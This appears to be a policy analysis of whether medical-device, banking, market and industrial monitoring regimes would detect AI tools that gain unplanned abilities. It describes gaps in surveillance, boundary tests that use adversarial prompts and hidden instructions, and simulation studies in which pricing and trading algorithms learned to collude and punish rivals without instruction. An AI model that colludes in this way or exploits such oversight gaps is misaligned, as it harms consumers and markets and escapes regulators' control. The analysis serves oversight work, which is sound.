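In August 2026, the FDA published its most detailed ideas so far about devices that use generative AI, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This is a discussion paper, not policy or draft guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, health care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because the FDA's 2019 paper on adaptive software led to important guidance only several years later.

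The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) outlines three possible kinds of monitoring: repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples, and checks for performance drift.

In repeated benchmarking, the device takes the same kinds of test as before release. If *s*ᵢ is its score on skill *i* and τᵢ is the minimum score set in advance, the device passes when

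*s*ᵢ ≥ τᵢ for every skill *i* on the list.

Testing covers only the skills on the list, so a device could gain a dozen other abilities between two rounds and pass both with identical scores.

Clinicians' review of samples is more open-ended, because an independent clinician who reads real conversations can notice something that nobody thought to test. The weakness is that rare events are easy to miss. If a fraction *p* of conversations contains an answer outside the device's purpose, and clinicians read *n* conversations chosen at random, the chance that they see at least one such answer is

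1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one conversation in 1,000 contains such an answer, a review of 200 has an 18% chance of including one. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance, and would then have to consider the answer worth reporting. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. That would make large samples practical, but those systems would need instructions to look for answers outside the device's purpose as well as wrong ones.

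Drift monitoring checks for declining performance caused by changes in patients, data or the underlying model. It could detect a new base model that performs the tool's intended task worse, but not one that only adds abilities.

#### A test of whether a device keeps to its scope

The FDA comes closest to testing for unplanned abilities with "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", one of ten proposed benchmark elements. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and so has a commercial interest in how the agency regulates them, describes the element in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Testers would try to push the device outside its purpose with adversarial prompts, hidden instructions, emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually change the subject. The device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests.

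This test would have caught the car dealer's chatbot that wrote computer code. Repeating it after release could also show that an update had weakened a device's refusals, as fine-tuning often does in experiments. But the test measures only whether a device's boundary holds, so an insulin device with a strong boundary would pass even if the model behind it could write malware. Makers would also choose the elements that suit each device's purpose and risk, so some devices might never be tested this way.

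The agency would also evaluate the finished device rather than the base model alone. This makes sense for patient safety because patients only encounter the finished device. But the filters stay on during testing, so the tests may miss changes in the model behind them.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the function acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and on how serious a wrong output would be. Innolitics notes that the presence of a language model does not itself raise the requirements. A device that gives low-risk information could therefore contain one of the most capable models available and still receive light scrutiny. The FDA would partly address this by considering how a realistic conversation might develop, including one that starts with information and ends with instructions to act.

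#### When the supplier changes the model

The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates when another company supplies the model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of updates or keep an old version available.

In 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a fixed performance test every night and looking for unexpected changes in the results. If the maker compared individual answers and not just the score, this could reveal a silent update within a day, even if average accuracy stayed the same. The maker would first have to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The test would show only that the model was different, so finding out what it could now do would take further tests.

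The FDA also suggests master files for base models. A supplier could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, and a device maker could refer to the file in an application without seeing its contents. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that drug makers already use a similar arrangement, which lets a gel capsule maker keep its recipe secret from the company that fills the capsules. Hall Render says a file could include the model's design, the sources of its training data, supported uses, known failures and promises about updates.

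Master files would give the FDA a description of the model behind the interface, which incident reports cannot provide. Reviewers could learn that a device with a modest purpose contains a model that writes code and operates other software. But hospitals wouldn't see the file, and suppliers may not bother to create one. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

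Innolitics strongly supports accepting less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, arguing that a pre-release study captures only one version of a model and one population. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The argument for monitoring is strong for performance, but the trade looks risky for unplanned abilities unless the monitoring includes repeated out-of-scope probes, because the existing reporting system would not make up for what testers failed to examine before release.

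### Are existing quality controls enough?

Much of the device industry thinks the FDA already has the tools it needs. RAPS quotes comments from two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and from the device maker Olympus, on an earlier FDA request, from 2025, about monitoring AI devices in real use. All three point out that makers must already run a quality management system, which includes collecting feedback, handling complaints, controlling products that don't meet requirements and making improvements. They think a separate system for AI would duplicate this work.

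It is reasonable to argue that medical device surveillance would work for a locked image classifier. Its maker knows when the model changes, because only the maker can change it, and ordinary complaint handling can catch a decline in accuracy if hospitals report it. The argument is weaker for a device whose model comes from an outside supplier. Lenz explains that under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but generative AI may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. If the maker never learns that the supplier has updated the model, the update won't trigger new testing.

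Under the quality system, makers also compare a product with its written requirements, which normally describe what it must do. A maker could add requirements about what it must not do. If UpDoc's specifications stated that the app must decline questions unrelated to diabetes, an essay on tax law would violate them, and the maker would have to treat it as a defect. The FDA would still not receive a report unless a repeat was likely to cause death or serious injury, but the maker would have a record and a reason to investigate. This change would cost little and need no new law, but it would not reveal abilities that the device keeps hidden.

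People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The companies do have better access to the model, but they see real conversations only if hospitals share them.

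### Europe and Britain

European makers have somewhat broader duties. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to report serious incidents, and also significant rises in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A run of minor oddities could therefore reach a regulator, which is less likely in the United States. When makers correct a safety problem, they must tell customers in a field safety notice. Ren and colleagues searched these notices and found 179 concerning 39 of the 903 devices. They sorted the problems into standard international categories such as output, software and usage. None of the 20 categories common enough to analyse describes a device that can do more than its maker intended.

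The European rules on clinical follow-up are more promising. Makers generally have to keep collecting clinical evidence after release, and one stated aim is to identify systematic misuse or off-label use and so check that the declared purpose is correct. If hospitals regularly used a stroke detector to look for tumours, a maker that took this duty seriously should find out. But the duty concerns what people do with a device, so follow-up would miss an ability that nobody has discovered. The EU's AI Act adds separate monitoring duties.

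Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025. Manufacturers must now gather evidence on devices in use, and they have 15 days rather than 30 to report most serious incidents. Faster reporting helps when something has gone wrong, but it doesn't extend the definition of an incident to unexpected capabilities.

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to test how the rules apply to new AI products. Its pilot included a Philips tool that drafts the concluding section of radiology reports and a Newton's Tree service that monitors hospital AI for performance drift. These projects mainly concern how well a product does its declared task, but a programme like this would be a good place to test for capabilities outside that task, because the regulator and the maker are already examining the product together and don't have to wait for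 an incident.

### An image classifier and a language-based tool

The table lists what each of these systems would probably reveal about a locked stroke detector and an insulin app that uses a supplier's language model. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested any of the systems with a planted extra ability.

| System | Locked stroke detector | Insulin app with a language model |
|---|---|---|
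| US incident reports | Missed strokes that harm patients; tumour flags would look like false alarms | Dangerous advice; harmless off-topic answers would go unreported |
| US change rules | Retraining by the maker, if it considers the change significant | The maker's own changes; a supplier's update only if the maker detects it |
| FDA discussion paper, if it became policy | Little, because the paper concerns generative AI | Off-topic answers in tests or samples, and possibly supplier updates |
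| EU rules | Regular use for another purpose | The same, and rises in minor incidents |
| British rules | Serious incidents, sooner than before | The same |

If surveillance missed an extra ability in the stroke detector, it would usually matter little, because the tool can only send an alert. The main danger is that the ability affects the alerts, as when an X-ray network recognizes which hospital an image came from and uses that as evidence of disease. Comparing alerts with confirmed diagnoses at several hospitals would detect this better than waiting for incident reports.

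The insulin app has more potential for surprise, but it is a regulated device, unlike many hospital tools that use language models. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies concentrating on administrative work. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that gives wellness recommendations and said it did not need to apply to the FDA first. Some companies in an FDA pilot called TEMPO can collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

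A tool's declared purpose can therefore keep it outside device surveillance even if it contains a far more general model than any cleared stroke detector. If an administrative tool gave device-like advice, as general models did in tests by Weissman and colleagues, it might meet the FDA's definition of a device, but its maker would not be collecting complaints about it as one. The hospital would probably be the only organisation able to notice.

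### Monitoring shared abilities in the hospital

Device surveillance follows one product at a time, whereas the capability-based monitoring that Kellogg and colleagues propose would cover several tools at once. If a hospital used one language model to summarise discharge notes, referral letters and test results, it would treat summarising as one ability and examine the evidence from all three tools together, rather than have three teams check their own tools separately.

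Combining the three teams' reviews makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose the model leaves out a drug allergy in one summary out of 200, and each team reviews 100 randomly chosen summaries a month. Each team then has a 39% chance of seeing the fault that month, while the combined sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including it. A team that finds a single case may dismiss it as bad luck, but two cases from different tools would suggest a problem with the model they share. This calculation assumes that the fault is about equally common in all three tools, which could easily be wrong if their prompts or documents differ.

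The approach has two advantages over device surveillance. It covers tools regardless of regulatory status, and it requires the hospital to know which tools share a model. If a supplier updates that model, similar changes in several tools on the same day would be a strong clue, even if each tool still met its own target. But vendors would have to disclose which models they use, and UpDoc's public summary shows that hospitals can't count on finding this in FDA documents.

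Kellogg and colleagues include safety guardrails among the things to monitor. A hospital could extend that monitoring with out-of-scope probes, which look for abilities that none of its tools is supposed to use. Each month it might ask the discharge summariser to write code, give a diagnosis or describe its own instructions, and compare the answers with the previous month's. A large teaching hospital could probably manage this. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres already examine their AI tools closely, but that it remains unclear who is responsible for checking that the tools keep working. Smaller hospitals would probably depend on the vendor to run the probes, and the FDA's reporting rules don't require vendors to do so.

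## Would bank and market supervision notice?

Banks would probably notice if a model started to predict badly, but they would be unlikely to notice if it could do more than they intended. The main American guidance on bank models leaves out generative AI, the kind most likely to have unplanned abilities, and a newer framework that covers it places no duties on banks. Market supervisors have detailed records of what trading algorithms do, but they mostly search these records for known kinds of manipulation. These searches could easily miss behavior seen in simulations, where simple algorithms have learned to work together to keep prices or profits high without being instructed to.

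### How a bank monitors its models

A large bank that uses a score to predict which loan applicants will fall behind on their payments lists the score in an inventory of its models. Before the bank first uses the score, specialists validate it by examining its design and testing it on applicants whose records the developers did not use. Once some loans have run for a while, the bank compares borrowers' scores with their repayment records, which is called outcomes analysis. In the meantime, it monitors for signs that applicants or market conditions have changed enough to make the score unreliable.

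The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes all four practices. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance American banks had followed since 2011.

All four practices depend on the model's purpose. Under SR 26-2, development generally begins with a clear statement of that purpose, testing evaluates whether the model performs as intended, and monitoring evaluates whether it is still "performing as expected". These practices would reveal an unexpected ability only if it changed the scores.

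Some of the guidance could help indirectly. It encourages managers to question unexpected results from the models they use, and it recommends extra analysis before a bank uses a model for something new. It also advises banks to consider the risks shared by models that rely on the same data or methods. A bank that did this thoroughly would know which of its tools use the same base model, something hospitals often cannot find out.

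Banks can largely choose how closely to follow the guidance. It is meant mainly for those with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank that considers a model immaterial may do little more than list it and monitor its performance. Banks might well treat a complaint sorter this way even if it were in scope, since no loan or trade depends on it.

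*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, explains how the new guidance differs from the 2011 version. The old guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new one sets no schedule. The old guidance also expected banks to get evidence from vendors about how they had developed their models. The new one recommends that banks understand a vendor's model and monitor its results, and acknowledges that they may never see the code or data. This is realistic, but it makes banks more dependent on a model's outputs when they assess it.

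### A stable score from a different model

One of the most common monitoring statistics in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved since the bank developed the model. The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants it expected in each band, *e*ᵢ, with the actual share, *a*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ).

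Suppose the bank set five bands so that each would contain 20% of applicants, and this month's shares are slightly different.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| Second | 20% | 21% | 0.0005 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 19% | 0.0005 |
| Highest | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0050 |

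Banks customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above about 0.25 as a serious shift. The total here is a twentieth of the lower threshold. An alert would require a much bigger change, such as a shift to shares of 32%, 23%, 18%, 14% and 13%, which would give a PSI of about 0.11.

The formula uses only the share of applicants in each band. If the bank shuffled this month's scores at random among the applicants, the PSI would still be 0.005, although the scores would be useless for lending. The PSI is therefore a weak test even of whether the model still does its job, and banks use it alongside other checks.

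A model could also gain any number of abilities without changing the PSI. A vendor could replace a simple scorecard with a fine-tuned language model, much as the stroke tool's supplier swapped its network for a general model. If every applicant got the same score as before, every *a*ᵢ would stay the same, and so would the index. Individual scores could also change without affecting the index, as long as the vendor adjusted the new model to put the same share of people in each band.

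Outcomes analysis is a much better test. It would quickly expose shuffled scores once enough borrowers had repaid or defaulted, though that can take a year or more. But it will show no problem if the language model predicts default as well as the scorecard did. The bank will probably welcome better predictions, even if they come from something the model has learned from the free text in applications.

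An unplanned ability might raise the PSI if it changed many scores. The bank would probably first guess that different people had started to apply, because the index is designed to detect that. It could distinguish the two explanations by rescoring a stored set of old applications, which also helps to reveal changes the vendor didn't announce.

### What the guidance leaves out

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence), describing both as new and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that detects card fraud, but these have less room for general abilities than the excluded ones.

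The boundary is also unclear because the guidance does not define generative AI, and narrow tools can use a generative model without generating anything for the user. A developer might take a language model and replace the part that produces text with a new final layer trained to output a probability of default. One bank could reasonably treat the result as an ordinary credit model, while another could call it generative AI and exclude it.

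The complaint sorter may fall outside SR 26-2 for a second reason: the guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and the sorter returns one of six categories. The definition also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, but that exclusion matters less because such software is so simple.

WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* reports that banks already use generative AI to write emails, assess credit risk and predict which trades will fail to complete, and that executives have to decide whether these applications count as models. A credit assessment made with generative AI could fall outside the guidance that covers a conventional credit score, even though both could affect the same applicant.

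Banks already differed on when to validate language models while SR 11-7 was in force. The trade publication Risk.net surveyed 13 banks, and its *Risk Management* page reports that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided according to the level of risk. This is sensible when staff and time are limited, but a bank judges the risk from the planned use, so a very capable model used for a routine task may receive the lightest check.

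SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but banks still have to manage it. Under the guidance, a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for anything left out. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports the decision not to force language models into an unsuitable framework but criticises the agencies for offering no alternative. It predicts that examiners will ask about monitoring anyway, because they can always ask whether a bank is operating safely.

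Bank supervisors seem to be asking about advanced AI, but a classifier with unintended general capabilities is unlikely to come up if it causes no visible trouble. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three American regulators have questioned banks about advanced models, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. Its sources also say that European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The supervisors are mostly concerned about cyberattacks and rogue agents.

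State attorneys general are also pressing Congress for formal rules on agentic AI, which the agencies had spent the year putting outside their guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The agencies have said they will ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

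### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (November 2026) helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, and it covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence, and their promise and potential, rather than machines that outperform people at everything. A chatbot and a fraud detector can both be super intelligence in this sense, although the framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems.

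The part of the OCC's framework most useful for detecting unplanned abilities concerns permitted use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, before deployment and again after a material change, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, what data it can access and what actions it can take.

Like a medical device specification that lists what a product must not do, such a record gives the bank something to test. If the complaint sorter's record prohibits it from drafting replies or looking up accounts, a tester can try to make it do both. The record also has the same weaknesses as the specification. Testing against it won't reveal abilities that nobody thought to list, and a supplier's update would prompt a new assessment only if the bank learned of it and considered it material.

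Performance monitoring under the framework may cover rare events as well as average results, if the rare events could cause material harm. This is better than a single accuracy figure. It would give a bank reason to look for one disastrous payment in a million, but probably not for a harmless answer that revealed an unrecorded skill in the model.

The rigor of testing may vary with how material the use is. The OCC suggests classifying uses by their possible consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

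That is a sound way to rank immediate dangers, but like the FDA's proposals, it gives nobody much reason to examine a capable model in a minor role. The bank would need to examine the drafting model before giving it more authority, such as permission to send what it drafts. The framework suggests reassessing uses when they change materially, which could prompt that examination.

Vendor risk is one of the framework's sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also suggests adapting model risk management to systems that rely on third-party or continuously updated models. That includes cases where a bank tests one version of a model and uses another. Regulators are reviewing the rules on vendors, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that they were still collecting comments in November.

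According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It could still affect what banks do, because a bank that knows what an examiner may ask has a reason to prepare an answer. Its effect will depend on whether examiners ask what a tool can do as well as what it is for.

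### Britain and the Financial Stability Board

British supervisors have taken a broader approach to the same problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, introduced supervisory statement SS1/23 in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The statement's five principles cover identifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the damage when they have weaknesses.

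SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, and slides from the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describe its expectations as applying to all model types. SS1/23's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a complaint sorter that returns a category could qualify. That is an advantage over SR 26-2, because the tool would at least appear in the bank's inventory.

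However, SS1/23 covers only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Smaller lenders can use the same language model without being subject to SS1/23. Since the PRA amended the statement in April 2026, the banks it covers must also assess their stress-testing models against it (Lagan, *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*).

Even where generative AI is included, the usual methods may not work on it. The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025 (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). At later meetings, several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). They thought it was no longer realistic to insist on understanding how a complex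 model turns inputs into outputs. If they are right, a British bank may have a proper inventory entry for a language model and still know little about its abilities.

International standards are less developed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, proposed twelve sound practices for AI in June 2026. The FSB (2026) encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them, but it cannot impose them on banks. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists practices on assessing risk, selecting models, managing performance and keeping people in control. XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026) adds that the proposals cover generative and agentic AI and apply until a system is retired. Model selection looks like the most promising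 stage to ask about unplanned abilities, because the bank can still choose a less capable model.

### Limits and shut-off switches in markets

Exchanges record every order, which gives market supervisors a big advantage over people who monitor hospital tools. A trading algorithm decides when to buy or sell and for how much, often much faster than a person could. If it used an unplanned strategy, the records would show every order, but somebody would still have to recognise the strategy.

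Regulators also require controls that act before anyone understands the cause of a problem. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to block orders with unusual prices or sizes, monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. These firms must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, a function known as a kill switch. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to markets to use automatic limits on orders.

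A failure at the American broker Knight Capital in August 2012 shows why these controls matter. It involved a software function that staff had forgotten. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had stopped using the function years earlier but left it in its order-routing software. New software reused the signal that had once activated the function, and a technician failed to install the new version on one of eight servers. When customer orders carrying the signal reached that server, the old function kept sending out orders even after the customer orders had been filled.

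Knight made more than four million unintended trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts or acted on them. The case shows that a change elsewhere in a system can activate a latent capability, and that a warning is of little use if nobody knows what it means. It is not evidence that models develop new skills, because the old function was ordinary code that people had written.

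Limits and kill switches work best against this kind of failure, which is fast, large and obviously wrong. An algorithm that makes slightly too much money from normal-sized orders would never reach a limit, and its owner would have no reason to shut it off.

Surveillance software searches for subtler misconduct. A common target is layering, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, trades at the resulting price and cancels the orders. *Best financial crime product and Best overall provider of the year*, an old and promotional article about Nasdaq's surveillance software Smarts, says that layering was historically hard to prove, partly because prosecutors had to show intent. The software helped by replaying the market so that a judge and jury could see what the trader had done.

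Surveillance can also fail without anyone noticing, in which case the absence of an alert is little evidence that the trading was proper. *Red alert* reports that Nasdaq had to tell users of Smarts that the software had not been working properly, which affected alerts for hundreds of products. WatersTechnology's *Citi Settles $15 Million Penalty With SEC Over Compliance, Surveillance Failures* describes an older case in which Citi failed to review thousands of trades over ten years, even though its employees were reviewing computer-generated reports.

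### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Suppose two shops sell similar products and each uses an algorithm to set its price. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. People who agree to keep prices high are running a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Could two algorithms arrive at high prices by trial and error?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main simulation, two algorithms repeatedly chose from 15 prices, and each could remember only the two prices from the previous round. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 15 choices in each, so each algorithm was just a table of 3,375 numbers. Each number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), was the algorithm's estimate of the long-run profit from choosing price *a* in situation *s*.

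The algorithms used a standard method called Q-learning. After each round, an algorithm updated one number in its table:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)].

Here π is the profit from that round, *s′* is the new situation, and the last term is the algorithm's current estimate of the best long-run profit from that situation. The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ controls how much future profit counts. The algorithms often tried random prices at first, then gradually did so less often. They could not send messages, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

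The researchers measured collusion with

Δ = (π̄ − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π̄ is the average profit after learning, π_N is the profit under normal competition and π_M is the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. Ordinary competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. The algorithms typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In a representative version the average was 0.85 with two firms, and it fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

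High prices alone might have meant that the algorithms were bad at competing. To check, the team forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both gradually returned to the old level. The punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. Economists expect cartels to maintain themselves this way, but nobody had programmed the algorithms to do it.

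This is a good example of a narrow tool learning an unplanned strategy within its task. The tool did not become general, since a table of 3,375 numbers has no general intelligence. The example also shows that a small model with no language or general training can surprise its makers if it keeps learning from its environment.

#### Objections from economists

The algorithms usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries to run that many, and its customers and competitors would change in that time. A company could train an algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then have to learn to cooperate with a rival it had not trained against.

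The result also depends on how the algorithms learn. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) showed that algorithms can end up with much more competitive prices if they also calculate what they would have earned at the prices they did not choose. A company might prefer this method because it learns faster. Automated pricing can therefore lead to collusion, but the experiments cannot show how often it does.

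The objection about time is weaker for language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on models such as GPT-4 set prices. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents set prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents began with general knowledge, presumably including some knowledge of how businesses compete, so the experiment is closer to the situation of a company that builds a pricing tool on a general model.

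*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) also provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, and could not inspect the software. The pattern is consistent with learned collusion but does not prove it.

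### Trading algorithms that learned to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) applied the same idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulation, several trading algorithms have access to an asset's true value. Other participants trade for reasons unrelated to that value, which creates noise. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders.

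An algorithm with information that the asset is underpriced can profit by buying, but a large order pushes up the price for everyone. If all the algorithms with this information buy aggressively, the price soon reflects the true value and little profit remains. They would earn more together by trading less. The algorithms also used Q-learning and could not communicate, yet they learned to earn profits above the competitive level.

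They did so in two ways. When there was little noise, each algorithm could detect from the price whether another had traded too aggressively, and it responded by trading aggressively itself. The threat of this response kept the others trading cautiously, much like the price cuts in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues.

When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms traded less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order sometimes lost money by bad luck, so the algorithm lowered its estimate of that strategy and stopped using it. It then had no new results to correct the estimate, which was now too low. The algorithm did correct estimates that were too high, because it kept using those strategies. Since all the algorithms learned in the same way, they all became too cautious. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one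 "artificial stupidity".

In both cases the market got worse for everyone else, because prices contained less information and trading became more expensive. But the simulation is much simpler than a real market, where firms use different methods, conditions change and a new competitor can profit by trading more aggressively. Nobody has shown that deployed trading algorithms have learned to collude like this.

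### Surveillance that looks for intent

Surveillance built to find intent would probably miss both kinds of learned collusion. The algorithms send no messages for investigators to read, and their orders are real offers to trade, unlike the false orders used in layering. Each firm's records would contain only an instruction to make a profit, and in the noisy market the algorithms themselves contain nothing that resembles a plan.

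Legal definitions make this harder. American law defines spoofing, the broader offence that includes layering, as making bids or offers with the intent to cancel them. American competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, so two algorithms that independently learn to charge high prices might not break it. EU market abuse rules are more flexible because they also cover orders likely to produce an artificial price, whatever the trader intended. Even under those rules, it would be hard to argue that an algorithm manipulated the market by trading too little.

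The bank's own monitoring probably wouldn't detect the collusion either. A colluding algorithm performs better than expected, and a firm is less likely to investigate unexpected profits than unexpected losses. SR 26-2 advises banks to respond when a model's performance deviates from expectations, which could include doing too well. But someone would have to ask why a strategy that should face competition was still so profitable.

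Examining trading results would work better than looking for intent. A 1990s case involving human dealers shows how. Nasdaq prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted prices ending in an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several leading stocks suddenly began quoting odd eighths, and the gap narrowed sharply.

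The two economists had no evidence of an agreement when they noticed that prices did not look as they should under competition. Regulators could search for similar signs among trading algorithms, for example by checking whether trading costs rise when several firms adopt the same kind of software. An unusual pattern would not prove collusion, since costs can rise for many other reasons, but regulators would know where to investigate.

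They could then repeat the test that Calvano and colleagues used, by running copies of the firms' algorithms together in a simulated market, briefly forcing one to compete harder and checking whether the others punished it. This would detect the first kind of collusion but not the second, which involves no punishment. The regulator would need copies from competing firms, because a firm that tests its own algorithm alone may never see the behaviour that appears when it interacts with another firm's algorithm.

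## Would industrial safety monitoring notice?

Industrial monitoring would detect an AI tool that pushed a plant towards a dangerous state, but it would probably miss abilities that the tool never used or used only within its permitted limits. Missing them matters less than in a hospital, because a well-designed plant has a separate system that can shut the process down whatever the AI does. That system protects well against a tool that adjusts a valve, but much less well against an assistant that advises operators or writes the plant's software.

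### How engineers keep a plant safe

Many chemical plants separate liquids in a distillation column, a tall vessel heated from below by steam. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares it with a target and opens or closes the steam valve to reduce the difference. This cycle, called a control loop, may repeat every second.

Suppose the column normally runs at 5 bar. At 6.5 bar, an alarm alerts an operator. At 8 bar, a safety instrumented system shuts off the steam, using its own pressure sensor, small computer and valve. This system responds the same way whether a person, a broken pump or an AI tool caused the rise. A draft of the main international standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), notes that safety usually depends on several systems that use different technologies, so the column would probably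 have a mechanical relief valve too.

That standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on such protective systems working correctly. Engineers specify what a safety function must do and how likely it must be to work, as Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory*. IEC 61508 sorts the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table uses figures from the engineering company itemis and the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

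| Level | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

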